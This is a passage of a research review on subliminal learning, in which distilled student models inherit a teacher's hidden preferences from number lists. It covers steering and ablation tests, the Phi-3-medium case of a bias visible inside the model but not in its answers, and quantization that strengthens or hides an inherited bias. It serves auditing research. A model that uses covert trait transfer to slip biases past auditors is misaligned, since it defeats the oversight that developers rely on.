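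Alignment does not show that the vector causes the behaviour, so Blank and colleagues tested that separately. Their Qwen students, trained by a cat-loving teacher, named the cat 67.7% of the time on average over six training runs, compared with 2.0% for the base model. The researchers took s from layer 10, multiplied it by 0.6 and added it to the base model as it processed each question. Without fine-tuning, the base model named cats significantly more often than before, though less often than the student did.

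For the opposite test, they did not simply delete the component along s, because that could put the activations in a state that the model never normally reaches and disrupt it for unrelated reasons. They replaced the student's component with the base model's:

h′ = h − (ŝ·h)ŝ + (ŝ·h₀)ŝ

Here ŝ is s scaled to length 1, h is the student's activations and h₀ is the base model's on the same prompt. The intervention undoes the effect of training along one direction and leaves everything else the student learned. It removed more than half of the trait behaviour.

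They ran matching tests on the teacher. When they ablated t while the prompted teacher wrote its numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. When they removed the system prompt and steered the base model with t instead, its numbers passed on the trait. The vector also accounts for some of the pattern in the numbers. Adding it at a single token improved the base model's predictions of the teacher's lists by about 32% as much as the full system prompt did.

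Results were similar when the teacher got its preference from fine-tuning, though the trait was weaker. The students named the cat 19.2% of the time after nine passes through the data. Steering the base model with s reproduced 58% of the preference, and ablating s from the student removed more than 80% of it.

The teacher vector also helped predict which traits would transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often the base model named the animal when steered with t, and how often a trained student did. The two rates correlated at 0.75. Steering never produced raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and no student acquired a preference for them. Peacocks were a partial exception, since steering worked well but the student needed ten passes through the data instead of two.

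In this case the internal evidence agrees with the behavioural evidence, and an auditor could have found the bias by asking about favourite animals. The case is useful mainly as a check that the internal methods work on a known bias. However, Blank and colleagues say that adding the vector s does not fully reproduce the Qwen student's preference for cats, and that removing s does not fully eliminate it.

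### The dispute over prompted teachers

Researchers largely agree that when a teacher gets its bias from a steering vector, the student's activations shift along that vector. Morgulis and Hewitt found this in four models. When they steered the teacher at later layers, the student's activations aligned most with the vector at later layers too. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher, the student's activations generally shifted the opposite way.

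Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, reached a conclusion that conflicts with Blank and colleagues' for teachers that get their bias from a system prompt. They trained students of steered and prompted teachers on 30,000 lists of numbers for each animal. The steered students' activations shifted strongly along the teacher's vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the researchers had applied it. The prompted students' activations aligned with the vector only slightly, in the last few layers, though these students had acquired the preference as well or better. The tokens that the shift made more likely were all forms of "cat" for the steered cat student in Gemma, but mostly unrelated fragments for prompted students.

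Hadley and Gultepe then froze the model and trained a single vector on the teacher's numbers. This transferred the preference better than LoRA did when the teacher had been steered, but did not reliably transfer it when the teacher had been prompted. They conclude that the data contains information about how the teacher got its bias as well as what the bias is.

The two studies differ in several ways that affect how far they conflict.

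| | Blank and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Vector compared with the student's shift | the shift caused by the teacher's own system prompt | activations for "Tell me about cats", minus the average over 55 animals |
| Where they measured the student's shift | at the marker that opens the reply | across the numbers in the reply |
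| Test of a single vector | extract it from a trained student and add it to the base model | train it from scratch on the teacher's numbers, at one layer |
| Result for prompted teachers | high alignment, and the vector produces the trait | little alignment, and the vector fails |

The alignment results are compatible. Hadley and Gultepe's prompted teachers never had the "Tell me about cats" vector added to them, so there was no particular reason to expect their students to learn it. Blank and colleagues instead compared each student with the shift that its own teacher's prompt caused. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* made a similar comparison that also supports Blank and colleagues' findings, though the trait-specific part of the alignment was modest.

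The failed vector training is harder to explain away. One possible reason comes from an experiment in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, in which Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher with a known vector Δ and tried to recover it by training another vector on the teacher's numbers. The first training step points along FΔ rather than Δ, where F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly each direction in activation space affects the model's predictions of the numbers. In a direction where F has strength λ, k training steps recover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of Δ, where η is the learning rate. Training therefore recovers Δ most slowly in the directions that barely affect those predictions.

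The student vector recovered Δ almost exactly from 500 lists when it trained on the teacher's full probabilities. When it trained on sampled tokens, as in hard distillation, it recovered Δ much less accurately, even with tens of thousands of lists. Sampling adds noise, and the process that restores the weak directions also amplifies the noise in them. In Chen and colleagues' model, the error left in a direction after long training is about 1/√(λN), where N is the number of training tokens, so it is largest when λ is small.

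If a system prompt shifts the activations mostly along such weak directions, a vector trained on sampled numbers could fail even though a single vector describes the teacher well, but Chen and colleagues did not test prompted teachers. Noise is also an incomplete explanation, because LoRA students learned the preference from the same noisy numbers. A system prompt changes the activations at every layer, and a vector added at one layer may be too simple to reproduce that, though Blank and colleagues added the student vector at every layer for Qwen.

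The dispute therefore leaves open whether one vector is enough to describe students of prompted teachers in every model. For an auditor, the low cosine may be the most important result. Hadley and Gultepe's Llama students of prompted teachers named the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time, yet their activations barely shifted along the vector for that animal. An internal audit with that vector would have missed a bias that an auditor could find by asking the student a single question.

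### Objections to internal evidence

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed that probes could learn to predict labels assigned to words at random, so a probe's accuracy may reflect the probe's training more than the model's knowledge. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed linguistic properties from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much its word predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much BERT depended on that property.

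The same problem arises with distilled students. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then trained chains of ten students from them, each on numbers that the previous model wrote. They scored the tenth students' shifts along an owl direction (activations for owl prompts minus activations for dolphin prompts) and a decoy direction (the difference between activations for two sets of dolphin prompts). The owl scores ranged from 11.8 to 14.3 and the decoy scores from 11.7 to 12.2. Contrasts built from neutral activations, with no owl content, had a 95th percentile of 9.1 to 13.0, so a meaningless direction could occasionally score about as high. A positive owl score alone was therefore not evidence of an owl bias.

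Steering distinguished the two directions. When Vo and colleagues added the owl direction to the base model at the most effective layer, every reply mentioned an owl. Adding the decoy direction never raised the share of replies mentioning an owl above 1.3%.

A second objection is that this test succeeded on a model that had never been distilled. The base model already has some representation of owls, so a direction built from owl prompts can make it talk about them whether or not any student has inherited a preference. The test becomes informative about the student when the direction comes from the student itself. Vo and colleagues measured how each tenth student had shifted from the base model and added that shift to the base model. At the highest strength they report, 21.1% of replies mentioned an owl, while the unsteered base model mentioned none in 300 replies. Adding the shift of a control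 student, from a chain that started without the owl preference, produced no mentions of owls.

Another of their chains shows why an auditor should not rely on the probe alone. Its teacher put so much text into its lists that few passed the filter, and the students did not pick up the preference. Students at three points along the chain still had probe scores 15% to 18% as high as their teacher's. When Vo and colleagues steered the base model with the tenth student's shift, one reply in 720 mentioned an owl.

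Steering can also work only because the added vector is very large. The highest strength in Vo and colleagues' main results added a vector about 93% as long as the activations, and some of the replies were degraded. Blank and colleagues found that steering too hard made a model name the target animal even when asked for its *least* favourite. In their tests on Llama and OLMo, they therefore used only strengths at which this happened less than 10% of the time. Training moves a student much less than a strong steering test does. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, students moved about 26% of the way along their teacher's direction. If a direction produces the trait only at several times the student's own shift, this is weak evidence about how the student behaves in use.

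Steering effects may not carry over to other tasks either. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that vectors taken from prompts about style lost much of their effect when the model had to summarise text or write emails. An auditor should therefore state which prompts a steering result covers, as with a behavioural test.

### The comparisons an internal audit needs

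Running the same test on something that should not show the trait can answer most of these objections. Four comparisons guard against the main mistakes.

| Comparison | What the auditor does | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | runs the test on the model before distillation | counting an existing habit as inherited |
| Control student | runs the test on a student of an unbiased teacher | blaming the teacher for an effect of training on numbers |
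| Random direction | steers or ablates with a random vector of the same length | crediting the trait with an effect of any disturbance |
| Another trait's direction | repeats the test with a direction for a different trait | mistaking a general shift for a specific bias |

Ablation needs a random direction as a control because removing any direction may weaken a behaviour. In one test in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, students shown ambiguous pictures tended to name their teacher's animal too early. Subtracting the student's average shift at the image tokens removed 40% of this bias, while subtracting a random vector of the same length removed 10%. Only the difference is evidence that the student's vector contributes to the bias. The auditor should also check that ablation leaves other abilities intact. Egan and colleagues report that removing the direction they found reduced an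 inherited trait without harming performance on the student's task.

Outperforming a random direction is weak evidence that a steering vector has a specific effect, because most random directions don't correspond to anything the model represents. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests vectors that make a model carry out a particular task. In a Llama model, the vector built for the task had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while four comparison vectors of the same length ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In a Qwen model, the task vector scored 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three structured vectors that were not built for the task scored between 0.61 and 0.67, so the effect was not specific to the task vector.

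*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses two stricter comparisons. One is a direction built by the same procedure from the same examples, but with their labels shuffled so that they no longer carry meaning. The other is a random direction, scaled until it disturbs the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real one does. The real directions shifted behaviour by 0.124 on average on the study's scale, while the controls stayed near zero. The study does not conclude that such a direction is the only way the model represents the behaviour, so an auditor who removes one direction from a student cannot assume that the bias has gone.

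### Internal measures that failed to predict behaviour

Before large language models became common, researchers often measured bias in word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed vector. A typical test checked whether the vectors for men's names were closer to those for career words than the vectors for women's names were. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) compared such scores with the bias of systems that used the embeddings to work out whom a pronoun referred to or to detect hate speech. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, they found no reliable correlation between the two, so reducing bias in the embeddings did not guarantee a less biased system.

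Later research on large language models has found that internal measurements sometimes agree with behaviour and sometimes do not. Blank and colleagues' steering results predicted which animal preferences would transfer. But *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that models represent a user's intent more reliably than they act on it. When users shared something of their own, researchers could read from three models' activations whether the users wanted it evaluated or simply acknowledged. The direction for this intent was nearly at right angles to the direction that tracked whether the model's reply gave feedback, with cosines of 0.09 to 0.13. Vo and colleagues note that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) detected a fine-tuned trait in a model's activations on prompts where its behaviour gave no sign of it. Distillation can produce the same mismatch. In *Subliminal Transfer of Positional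 Biases in Language Models*, researchers could measure and control a bias towards particular answer letters inside Phi-3-medium, but the bias did not appear in the model's choice of letters.

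## A bias present inside the model but absent from its answers

Microsoft's Phi-3-medium is the clearest reported case of a student model that inherited a bias without showing it in its answers. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the case and concludes that behavioural tests alone "cannot certify" that a distilled model is free of inherited biases. Whether one model can support such a general conclusion depends on what the researchers found in it.

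### The answer-letter study

Most research on subliminal learning uses preferences that mean something, such as a love of owls, but the answer-letter study tested a meaningless preference for one letter in multiple-choice questions. The student models trained on data that never mentioned this preference. The researchers repeated the procedure on eight instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests. For each one, they measured the student's letter choices, examined its activations and tried to steer it.

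In seven of the eight models, the student picked the teacher's letter more often. The shift ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the model the researchers studied most closely, masking the divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its size, leaving it indistinguishable from noise. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* had identified these tokens as carrying animal preferences. Token entanglement, the tendency of two tokens' probabilities to rise together, predicted which letters would transfer most strongly. Animal preferences can transfer without entangled tokens, so entanglement may strengthen a transfer that does not depend on it. The researchers also traced the bias to a direction in the late-layer residual stream and could steer the model along it.

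The researchers found five distinct patterns when they steered the other models. In Phi-3-medium, they found a clean representation of the letter bias and could control it, but the student's letter choices did not show the bias.

The abstract gives no figures for Phi-3-medium and does not name the one model in which the preference failed to transfer, though Phi-3-medium is the obvious candidate. It also omits the number and wording of the test questions, the error bars, the strength of the steering, the method for finding the direction, and whether the researchers trained control students.

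### The argument in four premises

The argument from Phi-3-medium to the general conclusion needs four premises:

1. The student has a direction in its activations that controls which letter it picks.
2. Distillation put the direction there, or strengthened it.
3. The student's letter choices did not shift towards the teacher's letter.
4. A bias that exists only as such a direction is still an inherited bias.

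If all four premises hold, a student model can have an inherited bias even if a behavioural test finds none. Each premise could fail for a different reason, and each failure would leave a different, weaker conclusion.

### How steering can exaggerate a direction

How much a steering result proves depends on how the researchers found the direction. One method is to train it by searching for the vector that changes the output most. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this search can inflate the result. They ran a model on two inputs, such as a favourable and an unfavourable film review, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying all the activations at the last point before the output changes the answer exactly as much as switching the input does. Copying only the activations along a single trained direction often changed it more, and in a small Qwen model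 it changed the answer about three times as much.

Copying the activations along one direction can shift the answer more than copying all of them. Let Δ be the difference between the activations in the two runs. Let w be the gradient of the log odds between the two answers, which measures how strongly the log odds respond to a small change in each activation. For small changes, copying all the activations shifts the log odds by w·Δ, and copying only the component along a unit vector d shifts them by (w·d)(d·Δ). Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these partial shifts add up to w·Δ, so one can exceed the total only if the others combine to shift the log odds the opposite way. A search for a direction with a large effect tends to find one like this. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of switching the input, most of the excess disappeared.

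According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a more serious problem is that copying activations along a chosen direction can work by switching on a pathway that stays dormant when the model runs normally. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that others dispute the dormant-pathway explanation.

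If Phi-3-medium's letter direction works through a dormant pathway, an outsider can use it to control the student, but the student never uses it on its own. The first premise then fails, and Phi-3-medium is not an example of a hidden bias. Behavioural audits would still have other limits, such as untested prompts. If the researchers computed the direction as a difference of means, as Blank and colleagues did, its measured effect is less likely to be inflated, because averaging activations does not select for a large effect.

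### Every model has letter directions

A direction that steers a model toward a letter is not by itself a sign of distillation. Leaving aside a final rescaling step, a model computes the logit of the letter C as u·h, where h is its activations at the last layer and u is a fixed vector for the token "C". Adding αu to h raises that logit by α‖u‖². This works in the base model, a control student and a student that favours D. It is a particular concern for Qwen, because the researchers found its direction in late layers, where activations are close to the output.

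Models also favour some answer positions without distillation. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports severe position bias in many models on questions in languages other than English, even when the models reason before they answer. Fine-tuning on numbers could change this bias for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference.

To attribute the bias to the teacher, the researchers would have to show that the student's activations moved further along the bias direction than a control student's did. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports evidence of this kind for other traits. It measures how far training on numbers moved a student's representations of unrelated images towards its representations of images showing the teacher's trait. Across 30 students whose teachers had an animal or colour trait, the average shift was 5.44% of the distance between the two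 sets of representations. For students of a teacher with no trait, it was −0.08%.

Without such a comparison, the Phi-3-medium result is compatible with a student that inherited no bias, in which case the behavioural test would be correct and the internal test's result would be a false positive.

### How a letter can gain and still lose

Even if distillation did push Phi-3-medium towards a letter, its choices could stay the same, because the top answer changes only when that letter overtakes its rivals. For example, suppose a direction adds 0.8 to the logit of C on a question where only C and one other option have a real chance. If C's logit is m below the other option's, C's probability is 1/(1 + eᵐ), and the direction reduces m by 0.8.

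| C trails by | Probability of C before | Probability of C after | Does the top answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.5% | no |
| 3.0 | 4.7% | 10% | no |
| 0.5 | 38% | 57% | yes |

If a bias adds a small amount a to an option's logit, the option's probability p changes by about a·p(1 − p). This change is largest at p = 50% and almost zero when p is close to 0 or 1, so the bias affects a model's answers mainly when the model is unsure. For example, if a model gives each of four options a probability of 25%, adding 0.8 to the logit of C raises C's probability to 43%.

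The same push could therefore raise the letter's share by 18 points in a model that is choosing at random and by 0.3 points in one that nearly always answers correctly. The spread among the eight models, from under 0.2 points to about 10, may partly reflect how confidently each model answered the test questions, so Phi-3-medium could have received as strong a push as the others. An auditor could check this by asking questions that have no right answer, or by comparing log odds instead of percentages.

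*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports a real case like this example. Students of an owl-hating teacher never named the owl as their favourite animal in sampled answers, and students of a crimson-hating teacher rarely named crimson. Yet on the same questions, these students gave those answers a log-probability 1.6 to 3.7 higher than the base model did, making them about 5 to 40 times as likely. An answer that starts at 0.01% would still be at only 0.4% after the largest of these increases.

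A bias can also leave the probabilities unchanged. Shifts along different directions add up, as in Tanyel and Ayvaz's calculation. If the student's shift along the letter direction adds 0.8 to the logit of C and the rest of its shift subtracts 0.8, the logit doesn't change. Ablation can detect this bias if the auditor measures the logit instead of only counting answers. Replacing the student's component along the letter direction with the base model's would lower the logit of C by 0.8.

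### More sensitive tests of the same students

Further testing could most easily overturn the premise that the student's answers did not shift. In at least one model, the researchers counted a shift of less than 0.2 points as transfer, so a model that inherited the preference can give nearly the same answers as one that did not. Detecting so small a shift by counting answers takes hundreds of thousands of questions. Without error bars for Phi-3-medium, readers cannot tell how large a shift the test could have missed.

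A null result may also hold only for the language or format tested. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* found that Qwen3-30B-MoE's performance was almost uniform across answer positions in English but fluctuated noticeably in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. Phi-3-medium's student might show its letter preference in another language or with differently labelled options.

Colour students show that whether an audit finds a bias can depend on which output it checks. Their representations of images moved towards their colour about as far as animal students' moved towards their animal. The researchers then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. Animal students raised the share of pictures showing their animal by 4 to 9 percentage points, while colour students produced pictures nearly identical to the original model's. This is probably because the generator takes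 the colour of a dress mainly from the word "dress", whereas the students had slightly shifted the representation of every word in the prompt. An auditor who looked only at the pictures would have found no colour bias, yet students of the crimson-loving teacher named crimson in most of their answers about a favourite colour, and a test that reads only a student's weights ranked the right colour first for 14 of 15 colour students.

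Scoring only a model's choices can also miss changes in its wording. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines 334 examples in which the teacher, its student and a control student all chose the same image. The researchers removed animal names and choice labels from the replies and compared the remaining words. The student's wording was closer to the teacher's on 168 examples, the control's was closer on 71, and the two tied on 95. This resemblance in wording does not amount to a preference for an animal.

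*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports students that look much like Phi-3-medium. The researchers tracked each student with a drift score, computed from the log-probabilities it gave to a fixed set of answers and weighted to separate a biased system prompt from neutral ones. Llama students of a whale-loving teacher named the whale 0.61% of the time, against 0.47% for the base model, but their drift score rose by 4.32 (standard deviation 0.77 across runs). Students of a dog-loving teacher named the dog 0.08% of the time, against 0.11% for the base model, and their score rose by 2.58. Liu and colleagues conclude that drift occurs even when it is too small to change behaviour.

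The drift score is computed from output probabilities rather than activations, so it is a fine-grained behavioural test. These students fail it after passing a coarser one, which means their bias can be found without an internal audit. The score is also an imperfect sign of the trait. Llama students trained on numbers from misaligned Qwen and Gemma teachers drifted further towards misalignment (1.24 and 1.32) than those with a Llama teacher (0.89), but their rate of misaligned replies stayed below 1% in all three cases. Numbers from a different model rarely pass on a trait, so the score may be responding partly to something other than the trait.

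If Phi-3-medium's student turns out to have shifted slightly, then its behaviour showed the bias all along and the test was too coarse to detect it. Even then, counting a student's answer letters in a single format cannot show that it is unbiased, though measuring the probability it gives each letter in several formats might reveal a bias.

### Vectors learned without a trait

Blank and colleagues describe several other students that learned, or may have learned, a vector without showing a trait. In one experiment, they steered teachers with random vectors, had them write lists of numbers and trained students on the lists. Within 1,000 training steps, the shift in the students' activations had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the teacher's vector. The students also predicted the steered teachers' numbers better than the base model did.

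This makes it more plausible that distillation put a direction into Phi-3-medium, because it shows that training can install a direction that no question about traits would reveal. But a random vector has no trait to express, while Phi-3-medium's direction controls letter choice, so there must be another reason the bias is absent from its answers.

Vectors for Gen-Z slang and baby talk gave a similar result, with students learning both vectors but not speaking in either style. The weakness of these vectors could explain this, since even the steered teachers showed the trait less than 20% of the time. That explanation does not fit Phi-3-medium well either, because the researchers describe its representation as clean and controllable.

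The peacock preference is a closer parallel. Steering readily produced it, but the student did not show it after two passes through the data. After ten, the student named the peacock about as often as the steered model did. The experiment recorded the students' answers but not their activations, so it is unknown whether the student already carried the vector after two passes. If it did, the unexpressed bias was an early stage of the expressed one. Phi-3-medium's student could be at the same stage, and training it for longer would test this.

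Other null results have depended on the training settings. Blank and colleagues could not transmit a preference for rabbits or frogs to Qwen2.5-7B. Feng and colleagues trained students of the same model at LoRA rank 1, with a learning rate tuned for each animal, and both preferences transferred strongly. So did a preference for kangaroos, which Cloud and colleagues had failed to transmit to Qwen. A preference for leopards still did not transfer reliably. Tang and colleagues found that, in Pythia-160M, the strength of the teacher's preference accounts for most of the link between how steerable a trait is and how well it transfers. A steerable direction alone is therefore a poor guide to a student's behaviour.

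Blank and colleagues' results do not establish that a fully fine-tuned student can carry a measurable vector without showing the trait. They found no trait in fully fine-tuned students of prompted teachers, and suggest that these students learned the vector too weakly for an effect to appear. But their direct evidence of weak learning comes from fully fine-tuned students of steered teachers, which reached cosines above 0.3 and did show the traits, though less often than LoRA students. The missing trait in the students of prompted teachers probably reflects too few examples, since full fine-tuning does pass on a prompted teacher's bias when there is enough data.

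Feng and colleagues' analysis of the weights shows that a direction can encode a trait but be too small to have much effect. They fully fine-tuned a student on a million examples from an owl-loving teacher, and it showed the preference 86% of the time. They then kept only the strongest direction in the change to each weight matrix. This produced the preference 2% of the time at its trained size and 52% of the time when enlarged to the size of the whole update. A steering test with a large vector resembles the enlarged version, but users encounter the direction at its trained size. This may also explain the researchers' control over Phi-3-medium's letter choices, if they steered it much harder than distillation had.

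### Two students with identical outputs

Even if better tests confirmed that the student's answers match a control student's, it would still be an open question whether the direction inside it is a bias. Two students, A and B, could assign identical probabilities to every token after every possible text, even though A has a letter direction whose effect the rest of the network cancels exactly and B has no such direction. No user, and no behavioural audit of any size, could tell them apart.

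On one view, A and B are equally unbiased, because a bias is a tendency in how a model behaves and A's behaviour shows no such tendency. Many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes none of the model's answers. If internal differences counted on their own, a model's bias could depend on details that affect nobody. A developer who refused to release A would also be giving up a useful model to prevent a harm that cannot happen unless the model changes.

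On the other view, a bias is a disposition. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and A is disposed to favour its letter even if it never does. Because A and B respond identically to every input, only a change to the models themselves can bring out the difference. Developers routinely make such changes when they fine-tune a model further, remove some of its weights or round them to save memory. A's cancellation works only if it is exact, so a change that weakens the opposing parts would make A favour its letter and leave B as it was.

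On the disposition view, bias has to be a matter of degree. Otherwise every model would count as biased towards everything, since enough fine-tuning will make any model favour C, and steering will do so at once. One student is more biased than another if a smaller or more ordinary change makes it favour the letter. An auditor can measure this by fine-tuning both students on the same unrelated data, or by steering both with the same vector at increasing strength, and recording when each begins to favour the letter. A student that needs as large a change as the control has no special disposition, even if a probe finds a direction for the letter in it.

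The disposition view is more useful to a developer who will modify the student, because it predicts what the modified model will do, but only the behavioural view matters to one who will deploy the student unchanged. The two views rarely conflict as sharply as they do over A and B. Separately trained networks almost never produce identical probabilities, and the answer-letter study reports only letter choices. If distillation moved Phi-3-medium along a direction that controls its letter choices, the letter's probability has probably changed on some inputs.

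### What a clean test can still certify

The general conclusion has a problem under either definition of bias. If a bias is a lean in the answers, Phi-3-medium's student had none under the conditions tested, and the case adds nothing to the familiar problem that an auditor cannot test every prompt. If a bias is a pattern in the activations, a test of answers could never have ruled it out, and no experiment was needed to show that. The experiment matters only if the internal pattern predicts how the student will behave in other conditions, such as under different prompts, after more training or after a change to its weights. The abstract reports no test of this on Phi-3-medium.

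Even if a student has an internal direction for a bias that its answers don't show, a behavioural audit can still set an upper limit on how often it picks a given letter under stated conditions. This is because the limit covers only the answers. The limit no longer applies once someone changes the weights, and rounding them to save memory is one of the most common changes.

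## The same internal bias expressed differently after quantization

Quantization stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and costs less to run. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop.

A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the program that rounds the weights (the quantizer) divides them into small groups, often of 64, and chooses 16 levels to suit each group. If a group's weights lie between −0.15 and 0.15 and its levels are 0.02 apart, a weight of 0.047 becomes 0.05, with a rounding error of 0.003.

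Developers usually train and evaluate a model at 16 bits, and they or someone else may quantize it afterwards. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, notes that the deployed version is often 3 to 14 times smaller than the one the evaluators tested. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, measured how quantization affects a bias that a student inherited from its teacher.

### An inherited preference for pandas

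Masud and Shefa used Qwen2.5-7B as the base model. They gave a teacher a system prompt expressing a preference for pandas and had it continue 30,000 lists of numbers, then had a neutral teacher continue the same lists. They discarded every reply that was not a clean list, sampled 7,500 from each teacher, and trained two students on each set with rank-8 LoRA. Before quantizing, they merged the LoRA additions into the weights, as a developer would before deployment.

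They then asked each student for its favourite animal in 50 wordings and measured the probability that the answer began with "panda". They measured the bias by its "net strength", the transfer relative to controls at the same precision, and reported this relative to its value at 16 bits.

| Version | Controls | Panda students | Net strength relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% | 1.00, 1.00 |
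| 8 bits, HQQ | 17.1% | 56.5%, 56.9% | 1.10, 1.03 |
| 4 bits, HQQ | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% | 1.23, 1.30 |
| 4 bits, NF4 | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% | 0.27, 0.30 |

Half-Quadratic Quantization (HQQ) uses evenly spaced levels and fits them to each group of weights. NormalFloat (NF4) places more of its levels near zero, to suit weights that follow a normal distribution. At 4 bits, both quantizers rounded the same 196 matrices in groups of 64, and the overall size of their errors differed by only about 4%. Yet HQQ strengthened the preference, while NF4 removed about 70% of it. The comparison is not informative below 4 bits, because HQQ at 3 bits cut even the base model's panda rate from 17% to about 3%, and at 2 bits the models no longer gave valid answers.

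Log odds give a fairer comparison than percentages. The log-odds gap between the panda students and the controls, calculated from the average probabilities, is 1.7 at 16 bits, 2.2 under HQQ and 0.6 under NF4. The quantizers therefore changed the strength of the push towards "panda", as well as how much of it showed in the percentages.

Quantization also makes the bias harder for an auditor to find. An auditor who counts answers to separate random questions would need about 22 questions per model at 16 bits and about 250 under NF4, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two rates.

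### Errors of the same size in a different arrangement

Masud and Shefa first tested whether any disturbance of this size would strengthen the preference. They added random noise to the 16-bit weights, scaled to match HQQ's error in each layer. The panda probability fell in all three independent draws, by 1 to 2, 6 to 9 and 20 to 22 percentage points.

They then altered HQQ's 4-bit errors, this time including the output layer. In one test they reversed the sign of every error. In four others they randomly shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, so each error kept its size but applied to a different weight. They did the same to the controls, using the controls' own errors.

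| Arrangement of HQQ's errors | Controls | Panda students | Net strength relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 17.5% | 65.2%, 71.6% | 1.33, 1.40 |
| signs reversed | 11.8% | 44.0%, 46.5% | 0.90, 0.90 |
| shuffle 1 | 10.8% | 44.0%, 53.5% | 0.93, 1.11 |
| shuffle 2 | 16.7% | 25.9%, 25.1% | 0.26, 0.22 |
| shuffle 3 | 15.8% | 70.2%, 76.8% | 1.52, 1.58 |
| shuffle 4 | 10.2% | 28.6%, 43.5% | 0.52, 0.86 |

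A simple approximation helps to explain this range. Let E be the list of all the rounding errors and g the gradient of the log odds of "panda" with respect to the weights. For small errors, the log odds change by about g·E. The size of E limits this change, but its sign depends on whether the errors line up with g or against it. Reversing every error should therefore reverse the effect, and it roughly did: the original errors raised the panda probability by 12 and 16 points, and the reversed ones lowered it by 9 in both students.

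Masud and Shefa argue that the large swings must come from the inherited preference because the controls barely moved. The controls did barely move under shuffles 2 and 3, which produced the two extremes. Under shuffles 1 and 4, however, they fell from 17.3% to below 11%, and the base model fell to about 8%. Rearranged errors can therefore also disturb models with no inherited preference, which accounts for part of the variation in net strength.

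No real quantizer would produce the shuffled models, because their weights are no longer limited to 16 levels per group. The experiment shows how two quantizers with equally large errors can have opposite effects, but not how often this will happen with commonly used quantizers.

### What stayed the same inside the students

Masud and Shefa also checked whether quantization preserved fine-tuning's effect on the weights. Let d be the difference between a student's weights and the base model's at 16 bits, and let d_Q be the same difference after quantizing both. They calculated ⟨d_Q, d⟩/⟨d, d⟩, which measures how much of the original change remains along its original direction. The result was 99.8% under HQQ and 99.4% under NF4.

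These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Quantizing adds to d the difference between the student's rounding errors and the base model's. The calculation covers more than six billion weights, and in that many dimensions an unrelated error is almost perpendicular to d. Even a random error a hundred times as long as d would typically change the result by only about 0.1%. The figures rule out a quantizer that erased the fine-tuning, but an error could alter the student's answers without noticeably changing the figures.

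NF4 suppressed the preference even though it disturbed the fine-tuning change less than HQQ did, which makes the result more surprising. The disturbance is the difference between the student's and the base model's quantization errors. These errors had a cosine of 0.88 under HQQ and 0.96 under NF4. If both errors have length e and their cosine is c, their difference has length e√(2(1 − c)), which is 0.49e for HQQ and 0.28e for NF4.

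The researchers also measured the direction in which training had shifted the students' activations, as Blank and colleagues had, using layer 14 and 200 prompts about numbers. After 4-bit HQQ, this direction had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.9 to its 16-bit version and kept over 93% of its strength. Random noise of the same size preserved the direction about as well. But HQQ raised the panda probability by up to 16 points, while the noise lowered it by up to 22.

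Masud and Shefa did not report this measurement for NF4. Their evidence that NF4 left the internal bias intact therefore comes only from the weights, and a probe might have found a weaker panda direction in the NF4 students.

Another of their tests separates internal bias from its expression more cleanly. They quantized only the output layer, which turns the final activations into logits, to 3 bits. Fine-tuning had never changed this layer. The panda students' rates fell to 41.3% and 42.0%, while the controls and the base model stayed near 17%. Every earlier layer was still at 16 bits, so the activations that led to the answer were the same as before, and any probe of them would have given the same score. The students' internal bias was therefore unchanged, but they expressed about two-thirds of their original preference.

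### Students that learned the preference openly

To find out whether any learned preference would be this unstable, Masud and Shefa trained two more students on 7,500 replies that mentioned pandas, selected from the panda teacher's answers to general requests. This training raised the panda rate to 98% within 20 steps, so the researchers used the students from step 9, whose rates of 50.8% and 51.2% were close to those of the students trained on numbers.

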